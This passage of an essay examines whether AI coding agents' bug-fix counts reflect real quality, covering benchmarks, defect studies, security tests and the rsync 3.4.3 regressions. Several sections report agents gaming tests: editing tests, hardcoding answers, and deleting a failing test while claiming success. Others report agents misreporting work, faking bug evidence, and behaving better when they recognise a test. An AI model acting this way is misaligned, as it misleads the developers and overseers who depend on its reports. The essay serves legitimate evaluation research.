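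OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but known solutions have been a problem there too. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. The auditing model classified 63% of the successes as cases where Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A retrieved fix may work well, but it is poor evidence that the model could fix a bug nobody has fixed before.

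A stricter test is whether a project's maintainers would accept the repair. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written pull requests without telling them who wrote each one. The maintainers also reviewed human repairs that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. METR adjusted for this strictness and still found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI repairs that had passed the tests.

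Half is too high an estimate of false fixes, because many of the objections concerned style, and a badly written repair can still remove a bug. But in other cases the change broke something else or didn't solve the reported problem. The agents also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to the reviewer, and the newest dated from late 2025.

### Agents that satisfy the tests and miss the point

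Machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well without doing what its users intended. It is hard to measure on ordinary bugs, because a hack and a good repair that both pass the tests are hard to tell apart automatically. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) got around this by altering the tests to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so a model that complied would fail every time, and any pass had to be a false fix.

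GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench problems when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when the tests included both the wrong version and the correct one. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected the test and returned the answer needed to pass, like the calendar fix that handles only the nurse's exact shift.

Small changes to the set-up greatly reduced cheating. On a set of shorter programming problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the instructions told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On the altered SWE-bench problems, it fell from 54% to 9% when the model could hand the problem to a person. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the models then did worse on problems that could be solved honestly. These models are now old, and real tests seldom contradict the instructions so directly. The experiment measures what a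 model does when it can't succeed honestly, but not how often that situation arises in ordinary work.

Larger programs leave more room for a gap between the tests and the goal. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of each feature alone, but not the tests that combined those features as a real user would. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The worst gaps between visible and hidden scores (the 90th percentile) grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

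In the most blatant case, the agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. It used an existing compiler to find the correct output for each visible test, then stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept the table because it selected programs by their scores on the visible tests.

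Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. They found that deliberate tricks were rare and that most failures came from features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones for this reason. Such failures are unfinished work, which people also produce. But they affect a count of fixes in the same way as deliberate tricks, because the program passes the tests it came with and the faults remain.

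More tests help only sometimes. When the agents could also see tests that combined features, the gap for one database task fell from 35 points to nine, but the gap for the compiler grew by 25 points. The reliability of a test result also depends on the conditions in which the test runs. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports on agents that had to get existing software running. In some cases, the agent wrote its own substitute for a missing component, and the tests passed only because of it. Telling the agents not to do this made it less common but didn't stop it.

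The most serious cases appear to be uncommon in ordinary use. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) had a language model judge 8,600 real coding sessions. It found severe overselling, such as declaring unfinished work complete, in 1.8% of the sessions in a public collection and 0.1% of those at Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. A team that merges thousands of changes a month could still have dozens of such cases each month.

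Less dramatic overstatement may be much more common, at least when the job is tedious. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review sets of files. In two-thirds of the runs the agent never opened some of the files, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. The runs with misleading reports missed planted defects almost twice as often as the runs that covered every file. So a second agent's approval may be weak evidence that a fix is good unless somebody checks what the agent read.

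The newest models differ widely in how often they reward hack. The safety company Gray Swan tested agents on 25 scenarios, not all of them about coding, and published the results in December 2026. Rates of reward hacking ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1% (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

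A model may get a low score on a test partly because it recognises the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a small experiment and calls it very tentative. The experiment added a line to one task saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs with the line and 34% without it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line made almost no difference (53% with it and 57% without). The experiment covered only one task, but it is a reason not to assume that the 4.1% also holds when nobody is testing.

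### Bugs that agents could fix but don't foresee

An agent can also do exactly what it was asked, pass every test without cheating, and still introduce a new bug. Patel and colleagues built a benchmark for this, Foresight-SWE, from pairs of real pull requests in which the second fixes a bug that the first introduced.

One pair comes from pytest, a program for running tests. A contributor changed pytest to recognise a virtual environment, a folder that holds the packages for one project, by looking for a standard marker file. Reviewers approved the change and the project merged it. Twenty-three days later, a regression surfaced. Environments made with the tool conda didn't contain the marker, so pytest was treating files inside installed packages as the user's own tests. A fix followed two days later.

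The researchers began with 11,609 possible pairs. Some came from explicit notes, such as a comment that an earlier change had broken something. For others, a program traced the repaired lines back to the change that last wrote them, and a language model judged whether that change had caused the defect and whether a programmer could have anticipated it. The researchers rebuilt the software as it stood before and after each change and ran the tests to confirm that the defect was present after the first change and gone after the second. That left 815 pairs. They wrote task descriptions and discarded the unsuitable ones, which left 492, and chose 212 of these for the benchmark, from 35 projects in four programming languages.

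The agent gets only the first task, with no hint about the defect that people discovered later. One set of tests then covers that task and everything that worked before, and a second set covers the defect. The main score, the foresight resolve rate, is the share of tasks on which the agent passes both sets.

Across 11 models, agents completed the stated task 60.7% of the time on average, but completed it and also avoided the later defect only 14.8% of the time. Claude Opus 5 had the best foresight score, 24.5%. Qwen3.8 Flash Next completed the stated task most often, at 92.0%, and did both 20.8% of the time.

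Most of the missed defects were easy to repair. The researchers judged that 125 of the 212 repairs would take under 15 minutes, compared with 47 of the original tasks. In one case, new code read a stream of values twice, although the stream could be read only once. All 11 models missed the problem, which a human fixed by changing one line.

To find out whether the agents lacked the skill to fix the defects or only the foresight to avoid them, the researchers gave five of the models a description of each defect and asked for a repair. The models succeeded 91.2% of the time, while their foresight score was 19.9%. Part of that difference arises because the foresight score also requires the agent to complete the original task, which was often harder than the repair. But the five models completed 74.5% of the original tasks, and only about 27% of those were free of the later defect.

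Asking the agents to think ahead helped somewhat. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol to consider unstated edge cases raised its foresight score from 18.4% to 31.6% and barely lowered its success on the stated task. Claude Opus 5 reached a foresight score of 35.9% when it reviewed its own finished work, but its success on the stated task fell from 77.8% to 68.4%. The edge-case instruction made Claude Sonnet 5 worse on both measures. In one task, Opus 5 avoided the later defect but then broke the original feature with extra tidying.

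A human programmer introduced the defect in every one of the 212 pairs, so those programmers would score zero on this benchmark, and the figures don't show that agents are worse than people. The researchers chose only tasks on which somebody had already introduced a defect, so the 14.8% figure doesn't mean that the other 85% of an agent's ordinary changes contain bugs. The benchmark also leaves out defects that nobody has found, and it doesn't penalise an agent for adding needless precautions to the code.

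The agents did worse on the defects that are harder for users to notice. They avoided the later defect in 18.5% of cases where it would have caused an error message, and in 12.5% of cases where the program would have silently given a wrong answer. If silent defects take longer to reach the tracker, as seems likely, the count of fixes will under-represent the bugs that agents miss most often.

### Earning credit twice

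An agent that repairs known faults better than it foresees them can earn credit twice, first for completing a task and later for fixing the bug it left behind. Patel and colleagues didn't test this. It is an inference from their figures, and it needs some assumptions: that users eventually report every one of the defects, that the same model gets the job of repairing them, and that it repairs its own code as well as it repaired the human code in the experiment. For 100 tasks like those in the benchmark, the five models would then have records like these:

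| Model | Tasks completed | Completed without the later defect | Later bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 92 | 21 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84 | 18 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78 | 25 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60 | 17 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 58 | 19 | 34 |

A manager who added up tasks and fixes would rank Opus 5 third, although it did the most work that needed no correction. An agent that foresaw every problem would have no later fixes and might look less busy than GPT-5.6 Sol.

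The real numbers would be much lower, because most tasks don't contain a hidden defect of this kind and users don't report everything. But agents do fix their own mistakes. In the projects that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed, most corrections came from the agent that had written the change. An agent can earn double credit without leaving bugs on purpose, and so can a person. In 112 of the 212 pairs, the first change was a bug fix, so the project's history shows two fixes where a more careful programmer would have needed one.

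### Anthropic's 800 fixes

Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic in April 2026. These fixes are a good test of these distinctions because the company also reported an outcome, a thousandfold drop in one class of errors in its API (the interface through which other programs use its models).

The count alone would be compatible with nearly everything above, such as split repairs, special cases written to satisfy a test, or fixes to earlier fixes. The 99.9% fall in errors in the running system rules out much of this, because code that merely passes its own tests wouldn't produce it. At least some of the 800 changes must have worked, unless an unrelated change removed the errors at the same time.

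Some of the 800 fixes may have mattered little. Suppose ten faults had caused 99% of the errors. Fixing those ten would have made errors a hundred times rarer, and the other 790 fixes would have supplied only the last factor of ten. The figure also covers only one class of errors, and errors are a symptom of bugs. A program that returns an empty answer instead of an error message will produce fewer errors without helping its users. There is no sign that Claude did this, but ruling it out would require knowing whether more requests succeeded.

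Anthropic doesn't say in the passage how the errors arose. It calls the fixes an example of "long-deferred cleanup" and remarks that solving other people's bugs is slow and painstaking. Both descriptions suggest old faults in code that people wrote, which would make this like the case of the cleanup team. But Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic rose from a few percent before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026, so a cleanup deferred for only six months could have included a lot of code that Claude wrote. If Claude had introduced the errors over the winter and removed them in April, Anthropic could have reported the same 800 fixes and thousandfold drop.

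## Whether AI-written code has more defects, and whether checking keeps pace

Coding agents could speed up a team without giving it more bugs to fix if their code had far fewer defects than human-written code. Better checking before release could also keep the extra defects from reaching users. The inflation argument assumes that neither has happened on a large enough scale.

Researchers have tested this mostly on open-source projects, where anyone can read the commits. Their studies variously count warnings, defects and incidents, which are easy to confuse when quoting the results. A warning comes from a static analyser, a program that reads code without running it and flags suspicious patterns, such as a function with too many branches. A defect is an actual fault in the code. An incident is a failure of the running software that affects users, such as an outage. In the calendar application,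 an analyser might flag the code for repeating events as too complicated and miss the midnight problem. The dropped night shifts are the defect, and if payroll then underpays 300 nurses, the company has an incident.

Most of the large studies count warnings, because a computer can produce them for thousands of projects without anyone judging each case. But many warnings are harmless, and many bugs trigger no warning.

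### More code and more warnings

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. It dated adoption from the first commit of a file containing instructions for Cursor. It compared these projects with 1,380 that never adopted Cursor but had a similar record of activity and contributors over the preceding six months.

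They then compared the changes in the two groups (a difference-in-differences design). For example, if warnings had risen by 40% in the adopting projects and 10% in the others over the same months, they would have attributed roughly the 30-percentage-point difference to Cursor, assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

In the first month, the projects that adopted AI added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. After two months that gain had disappeared. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed up. In a further statistical model, the accumulated warnings and complexity appeared to slow later work.

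The comparison group makes this better evidence of cause and effect than a before-and-after count. But the projects chose when to adopt Cursor. A team may install it because they are about to build a large feature, which would have added code and warnings even without Cursor. Matching projects on the previous six months doesn't account for what they planned to do next.

The 30% rise is in total warnings, and a growing project also collects more warnings even if its code is no worse. The rise in complexity remained after He and colleagues accounted for changes in velocity.

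The short-lived gain in velocity weakens the inflation argument. If a team codes faster for two months and then returns to its old pace, its extra bugs arrive in a single wave, and its fix count should eventually fall back too. But the gain was measured with early tools and mostly on small projects (the median had three contributors). At Anthropic, code merged per engineer was still climbing in the second quarter of 2026, more than a year after the rise began.

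Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, studied individual commits instead of whole projects. They collected 302,600 commits with an explicit trace of GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, from 6,299 projects active between January 2024 and March 2026. They ran static analysers on the code just before and after each commit, and attributed a new problem to the commit only if it was on a line the commit had changed.

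The analysis flagged 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but not wrong. The remaining 52,000 or so, about 17 for every 100 commits, concerned correctness or security, though an analyser's finding is not a confirmed bug.

Depending on the assistant, only 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced any issues. Those commits must have introduced between 11 and 21 issues each on average, so a minority of commits strongly influences the total.

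Liu and colleagues also found that 22.7% of the issues they could track were still present in the latest versions of the projects. The other 77.3% had disappeared, but not all of them were necessarily fixed. They identified each issue by its type and the code around it, so deleting the file or rewriting the surrounding lines would also have made the issue disappear.

Some of the issues led to recorded fixes. In hysteria2, Copilot committed code that ran a system command in a way that could let an attacker add their own commands. A later commit, also made with Copilot's help, removed the risk, and its message began "Improve code security". Someone counting security fixes would credit the second commit without noticing the first. In Intel's librealsense, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the program failed when it reached that line. The maintainer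 added the definition three weeks later.

These figures cover only AI commits. They show that AI-written code adds problems, some of which last, but not whether people would have added fewer.

Agents also introduce problems while fixing bugs. *Beyond Bug Fixes* examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by five agents in 206 Python projects, running the analyser SonarQube before and after each merge. The paper counted 190 fixes (16%) that introduced at least one new issue. SonarQube classified 48 of the 1,190 new issues as bugs, or about one for every 25 fixes. Nearly half of those bugs were calls to a function with the wrong number of arguments, which usually stop a program as soon as it reaches them.

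One in 25 is lower than the flow model's 0.1 new defects per fix. But static analysis finds only faults visible in the code itself, so the true figure is probably higher. For example, the calendar fix that handled only the nurse's exact shift would pass static analysis.

In this study, the agents with the most issues were mostly those that made the largest changes. Cursor's fixes introduced an average of 8.3 issues each and those of OpenAI's Codex 0.5, but a single pull request accounted for 233 of Cursor's 331 issues. When the researchers divided the issues by the number of lines changed, the differences between agents were no longer statistically significant, although Cursor's median remained higher. The study didn't include human fixes, so it doesn't show whether people's fixes of the same size would have introduced fewer issues.

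### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

To count defects instead of warnings, researchers usually begin with the repairs and work backwards. The standard method is SZZ, which takes its name from its three inventors' initials. It works in three steps:

1. Find the commits that fixed bugs, usually by searching their messages for words such as "fix", "bug" or "crash".
2. List the lines that each fix changed or deleted.
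3. Look up which earlier commit last wrote those lines, and label it as the cause of the bug.

In the calendar application, the July fix replaces the line that compares only times of day. The project's history shows that a March commit added this line, so SZZ correctly traces the bug to that commit.

The method often goes wrong. If somebody had re-indented the line in May, a simple version of SZZ would attribute the bug to the May commit. If the fix only adds a missing check, SZZ has no old lines to trace. It may misidentify bug fixes, counting a commit called "fix typo in manual" and missing a real fix called "handle overnight events". Programmers often tidy nearby code while repairing a bug, and SZZ then attributes the bug to whoever wrote the tidied lines. It also misses latent defects, because it can only trace bugs that somebody has fixed.

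*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* uses a common implementation of SZZ and cites an earlier test of that implementation's accuracy. In the test, only 39% of the commits it flagged had caused a bug (precision 0.39), and it flagged about two-thirds of all the commits that had caused one (recall 0.67).

Errors like these make two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose people introduce bugs in 10% of their changes and agents in 15%. With the precision and recall above, SZZ would flag about 17% of the human changes, most of them wrongly. If it also wrongly flagged the same share of agents' bug-free changes, it would flag about 20% of all agents' changes, and agents would appear only 16% worse than people when they were actually 50% worse.

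The researchers compared 2,275 merged pull requests by five agents with 2,275 by people, drawn from the same popular Python projects in the same periods, up to November 2025. They divided the time between each project's first and last agent pull request into four equal parts. In every part, a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of people's had caused a bug, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last part.

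They describe even that difference as negligible, with an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.068. For two groups of equal size, this corresponds to a gap of at most about seven percentage points, but that gap can still be large relative to the defect rates. If about 10% of all the pull requests had caused bugs, the rates would be roughly 8% for agents and 12% for people. An agent with two-thirds of the human defect rate would be a real improvement, though a team could cancel it by merging 50% more code.

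The agents may have come out slightly ahead because of the tasks they did. Documentation, dependency updates and tests were among their most frequent jobs, and documentation changes seldom break anything. The researchers matched the pull requests by project and period but not by task. Size is a less likely explanation, since the two groups changed similar numbers of lines, and SZZ's random errors don't explain the difference.

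Reviewers had also filtered the agents' work more heavily. Projects merged about 85% of people's pull requests, while the estimated chance that an agent's pull request would be merged ranged from 84% for Claude Code down to 43% for Devin. Merged changes are the right ones to study for predicting the number of bugs in a project, but the low defect rate may depend on reviewers having time to reject more than half of what an agent like Devin proposes. If the number of pull requests grows tenfold and the number of reviewers doesn't, some changes that reviewers would now reject will probably be merged.

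The agents' bug-inducing share also fell significantly between the second and third parts of the period. The agents may have improved, or people may have learned to use them better. There was also less time to find and fix faults in the newer changes, which would lower the share on its own.

### What the word "fix" shows

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million code repositories. For three agents that commit directly to projects, they compared the agent's commits with human commits in the same projects:

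| | Claude Code | OpenHands | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits with bug-fix words | 55.4% | 48.2% | 37.6% |
| Human commits with bug-fix words | 41.8% | 35.9% | 30.0% |
| Agent commits later undone | 1.1% | 1.38% | 0.17% |
| Human commits later undone | 1.6% | 1.03% | 0.90% |
| How often agent commits come just before human fixes, relative to chance | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

Claude Code's commits were 1.32 times as likely as people's to mention a bug fix. This might be because the agent was fixing bugs it had introduced, or because it was unusually diligent about fixing bugs in general.

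Khosravani and Mockus think people give these agents more maintenance work. Their best evidence comes from Devin, which works through both pull requests and direct commits. By the same classification, its pull requests were 27% fixes and 45% new features, while its commits were 46% fixes and 21% new features. Since the tool was the same, they conclude that the mix of work depends on how people use it.

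That is plausible, but self-correction could produce the same numbers. A pull request called "add repeating events" may contain one commit that adds the feature and three that repair it before the merge. Counting by title gives one feature, while counting by commit gives one feature and three fixes. In Meiklejohn's project, 24% of the commits were fixes for Claude's own mistakes, so this can happen on a large scale.

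The wording of commit messages could also affect the ratio. On a sample of 288 commits, the word search found 82% of the real fixes, and 91% of the commits it selected were real fixes. Agents often write longer and more formulaic messages than people in a hurry, so the search may find a larger share of agents' fixes. If it found 95% of agents' fixes and only 72% of people's, the ratio would be 1.32 even if both fixed bugs equally often.

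Fixes made up a larger share of all commits in 18 of 20 projects after they adopted Claude Code, with a median increase of 9.9 percentage points. This is harder to explain by a division of labour, because the share would have stayed the same if Claude Code had only taken over repairs that people used to make. These projects were either fixing more bugs relative to their other work or describing more of their work as fixes. The extra fixes could have been for old bugs or new ones, and the sample had no comparison group to show whether the share would have risen anyway.

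The last row of the table seems to be evidence against new bugs. It comes from a rough version of SZZ that looks at files instead of lines. For each bug fix by a human, the researchers checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. This happened only a third as often as expected from Claude Code's share of the project's commits.

Khosravani and Mockus call this the weakest of their quality measures. Between 15% and 46% of later commits were missing from the archive, so the commit that appeared to come just before a fix often wasn't the one that actually did. They tested the file method against ordinary SZZ on 357 cases, and the two agreed on whether a person or an AI had caused the bug in 99% of them. But both methods attributed about 98% or 99% of the bugs to people, so a method that always picked a person would have agreed with SZZ nearly as often.

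The measure also counts only the fixes that people made. Suppose Claude Code writes and repairs all of a program's calendar code, while people write and repair all of its payroll code. No human fix would follow a commit by Claude Code, however many bugs the calendar code had. Real projects are less neatly divided, but in the projects that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied, the agent that wrote a faulty change also opened most of the corrections.

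Comparisons with human code are also difficult because much AI-written code looks human in the records. Khosravani and Mockus combined several methods and found 850,157 commits made with Claude Code. A search for its official account alone found 28,154, or 3.3% of that total. Cursor left no trace in the commit records they searched. If the "human" group contains a lot of unlabelled AI code, the two groups will again look more alike than they are.

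There is little evidence that agents' changes are either much buggier than people's or clearly better, so rough equality is the most reasonable guess for the agents of 2025. Anthropic similarly reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by the middle of 2026, though they didn't all agree. The company expects it to be better within a year. Equality is enough for the inflation argument, because the number of bugs grows unless the defect rate falls as fast as velocity rises.

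### Security tests of generated code

Security tests offer a more controlled comparison, because every model gets the same tasks. The best-known series comes from Veracode, which sells software security testing and so stands to gain from bad results. Veracode gives models ordinary programming tasks in Python, C#, JavaScript and Java where a careless solution would contain a known type of flaw. The instructions don't mention security.

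Models had barely improved by this measure for a long time. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, published in summer 2026, tested 11 new models on 80 tasks and found an average pass rate of 56%. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter But Not Safer* (2026) reports that almost all the code compiled, so the models' ability to write valid code had improved much faster than their ability to write secure code.

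In October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since 2025, an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing first place at 73%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compared the results by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | What an attacker could do | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Read or forge protected data | 87% | 87.4% |
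| SQL injection | Slip commands into a database query | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in another visitor's browser | 15% | 18% |

The fourth type was log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's records. Since the other three rose by three points at most, log injection must account for most of the six-point gain in the average. Vonk, who discloses using Opus 5.5, also notes that Veracode's announcement doesn't give the number of tasks of each type. If there were again 80 tasks, divided evenly among the four types, the rise for cross-site scripting would be about half a task per model.

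The October announcement gave 68% as the previous record, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini the previous November. So by Veracode's own figures, the best score rose by only one point in about a year. The averages depend partly on which models the company chooses to test, and it tested 18 in October and 11 in the summer.

Veracode chose tasks where security matters, so its 38% failure rate doesn't apply to AI-written code in general. The figures also don't include human programmers, who might fail many of the same tasks. They are more useful for measuring improvement. The failure rate fell from 44% to 38%, a drop of about one-seventh, so a team that wrote 16% more code of this kind would have as many flaws as before. Most teams that use coding agents heavily have probably increased their output by more than that.

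These tests measure what models write before anyone checks it. A company that runs a security scanner on every change, or tells the model to watch for these flaws, could get much better results.

### Testing at the speed of coding

Hao He and colleagues identified quality assurance as a major bottleneck for projects that adopted Cursor. People can't read ten times as much code as before, but AI can also write tests and review changes, which would reduce the effort of checking as well as coding.

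Dan Luu argues in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that automated tests can replace most human code review. Luu spent a decade at Centaur, a small processor design company with about 20 designers and 20 test engineers. By default, nobody reviewed the code. Instead, about 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock, with roughly 800 generating new tests and the rest repeating old ones. The company kept every test that exposed a bug, and the full collection eventually took three months to run. By Luu's account, Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

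Most programmers write tests by hand, choosing an input and the correct answer, and run the same tests after every change. At Centaur, a program generated the inputs at random. Luu argues that a thousand different tests are more likely to find a bug than one test run a thousand times.

For the calendar application, such a program could create thousands of random events and check that each one appears on the calendar. Nobody would need to think of testing night shifts, because some random events would run past midnight. The method needs a rule that correct software always obeys, such as "every saved event appears". A rule like that is harder to state for the layout of a web page than for a calendar. Programmers often tell Luu that the method works for processors but not for their kind of software, and Luu replies that it has worked on every kind anyone has suggested so far.

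Luu estimates that Centaur spent 55% of its effort on testing, so it could have built at most 2.2 times as much by doing none. A team whose agents write code ten times faster could accept that slowdown and still build much more than it did without them.

AI makes such tests much easier to set up, but Luu doesn't think it designs them well. When told only to "write tests", models produce tests that experienced programmers find nearly worthless. The compiler engineer Em Chu describes them as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". A random tester written by a model usually finds real bugs within minutes, but it misses obvious kinds of input unless a person directs it. As of mid-2026, Luu had not found a way to keep a testing loop improving without outside feedback, such as complaints from users. Luu warns that "everything that's not constrained from degrading will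 rapidly degrade" in a project that merges hundreds or thousands of pull requests a day.

An AI's report of a test can also be false. In 2025, Luu asked Codex to find the commit that had introduced a bug. Codex eventually made a convincing video of the feature working before one commit and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce this by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial environment to fake the failure. Luu has since found that independent agents can filter out many false bug reports by checking each other's evidence.

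Luu's case rests on one company and one programmer's experience. Luu thinks ordinary software companies ship bugs perhaps a thousand times as often as that company, but this is a guess. The case does show that a team can ship reliable products without a person reading every change if it invests heavily in tests, but it gives no reason to think that most teams will do so. Luu runs into more bugs now than a decade ago, even though good testing has never been easier.

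### AI review and past incidents

The best evidence about incidents is Anthropic's estimate that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a substantial share, because those bugs had got past some very good engineers and caused trouble for users.

The estimate was still made in hindsight by the company that sells the reviewer. A reviewer that flags nearly everything would also catch many old bugs, so the rate of false alarms matters, and Anthropic doesn't give it alongside the estimate. Past incidents may also be a poor guide to future ones, because some of those bugs may date from when people, not Claude, wrote nearly all of the company's code.

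Automated review can at least keep up with the volume of code, since a company can run more copies of the model. It could also review each change several times. If each review independently caught a third of the remaining bugs, five reviews would leave (2/3)⁵, or about 13%, of the original bugs, which would almost offset an eightfold increase in code.

However, repeated reviews are unlikely to be independent. A second copy of the same model will tend to miss what the first missed, and different models can also miss the same problem. All 11 models tested on Foresight-SWE missed the same one-line problem. Random testing may add more than another review because it doesn't depend on a model noticing the fault. In Luu's experience, it also finds more bugs than asking a model to look for them, with fewer false alarms.

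### Choosing how many bugs to have

Finding more bugs helps users only if somebody fixes them. In *You can just choose how many bugs you want now*, Nolan Lawson describes reviewing code with three agents at once. In a complex system, the agents find about as many bugs as the programmer asks for, including old ones unrelated to the change under review, so the programmer has to decide when to stop.

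Stopping early can be sensible, because each fix still takes thought and may complicate the code or introduce another bug. Lawson has tried telling an agent to review the code, fix everything above low severity and repeat. This can work, but the agent tends to add a special case for every bug until the program is hard to follow. Lawson compares the result to the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' orbits to make their predictions fit. A person may see that a simpler design would remove a whole class of bugs at once, which would be a better repair but might count as only one fix.

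Lawson sees little sign that software has become more polished since AI coding arrived, and concludes that people's tolerance for bugs hasn't changed. When productivity rises tenfold, managers tend to expect ten times as many visible features. AI bug reports wear programmers out, and Lawson suspects that many programmers ignore all but the most serious bugs. The result could be more reliable software, or more apps with more features that are just as buggy as before.

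If finding bugs takes little effort, the fix count also depends on when a team decides to stop. Suppose two teams have identical software with 500 minor bugs. One lets its agents fix 40 this month, and the other lets them fix 400. The second team's count is ten times as high because it ran its agents for longer. Its software may be better as a result, unless the special cases the agents added to the code have made new bugs easier to introduce.

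## Bug rates per commit, per line and per release

Dividing a bug count by the amount of code is the obvious way to adjust for more code having more bugs, but faster coding also increases the amount of code, and a team can increase it without doing anything useful.

Defect density is the number of defects per 1,000 lines. Coverity Scan's static-analysis report on the file-copying program rsync lists 53 outstanding defects in 60,527 lines, a density of 0.88. These defects are warnings, not confirmed bugs. Adding 60,000 wordy but harmless lines would lower the density to 0.44 without fixing any of the defects. Good work can also raise the density. If a programmer replaces 2,000 tangled lines containing four bugs with 200 clean lines containing one, the density of that code rises from two to five.

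Bugs per commit is just as easy to lower, because a commit can be any size. A team with 40 bugs in 200 commits can halve its rate by splitting every change into two commits. In *Corrective Commit Probability*, Amit and Feitelson calculate a related figure, the share of commits that fix bugs, for 7,557 GitHub projects. They propose it as a measure of the effort that goes into fixing, not of quality. In the flow model, if each change and each fix is one commit, this share falls from 8% to 3.6% when the team goes from 100 changes a month to 1,000, even though the team leaves behind seven times as many defects.

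The change failure rate is the share of releases that cause a failure for users, such as an outage or a fault that needs an urgent repair. Suppose 10 of a team's 100 releases fail in one quarter. The team then adopts coding agents and puts out 600 releases in the next quarter, of which 30 fail. The rate halves, from 10% to 5%, but the number of failures triples. If each failure stops customers from working for an hour, they lose 30 hours instead of 10.

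The team may not even have become more careful. Perhaps 500 of the 600 releases were trivial, such as a reworded button, and 20 of those failed. The other 100 were like the team's earlier releases and accounted for the remaining 10 failures, so they failed at the same rate as before.

### rsync in May and June 2026

The best-known argument over such a rate concerns rsync, which many backup systems use. Dwyer writes in *Go Hug an Open Source Maintainer (and is Rsync Slop Now?)* that Andrew Tridgell co-created rsync, handed it to another maintainer around 2002, and returned in 2024 when that maintainer stepped down.

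The surge in AI-generated security reports that hit curl also hit rsync. Tridgell decided to make rsync's tests much broader, search for flaws himself, and add protections against flaws nobody had found yet. He used AI tools for some of the work because, as he wrote in a post quoted by OSnews, he is retired and would "rather be out sailing".

Version 3.4.2 of rsync came out on April 28, 2026. Version 3.4.3, a security release that fixed six vulnerabilities, followed on May 20. In two of them, an attacker could replace a folder with a symbolic link (a pointer to somewhere else on the disk) just before rsync used it, making rsync read or overwrite files outside the permitted area. After the fix, rsync refused paths that led out of that area.

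Some people used such paths in their backups for good reasons. An incremental backup copies only the files that have changed, so rsync has to compare today's files with an earlier copy, which may be in a neighbouring folder. According to rsync's changelog, version 3.4.3 rejected some of these folders when it ran as a server with a particular setting.

Jeremiah Fieldhaven complained on the social network Mastodon that rsync 3.4.3 had broken incremental backups, and pointed to 36 commits "by tridge and claude" since 3.4.1. On May 30, somebody posted a screenshot of the complaint in rsync's issue tracker and, in a profane title, accused the project of vibe coding (letting an AI write code without much checking). More than 300 comments followed. Some were thoughtful, but one user posted drawings of violence against the maintainer. OSnews quantified the critics' case, reporting that a stable program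 of about 65,000 lines had gained 16,000 lines and lost 6,000 within a few weeks.

According to Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.4.3 Regressions Trigger Debate Over AI-Assisted Code*, Tridgell replied that he had designed the new test suite himself, used Claude for the grunt work, cross-checked it with two other AI tools and reviewed every part. He conceded that 3.4.3 had broken some valid but uncommon uses, which neither the existing tests nor his manual checks had covered, and said he had put security first.

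Version 3.4.4 fixed many of the regressions on June 8. According to the project's website (rsync, 2026), they occurred because the tests had been too narrow and a security release can't have a wide public trial beforehand.

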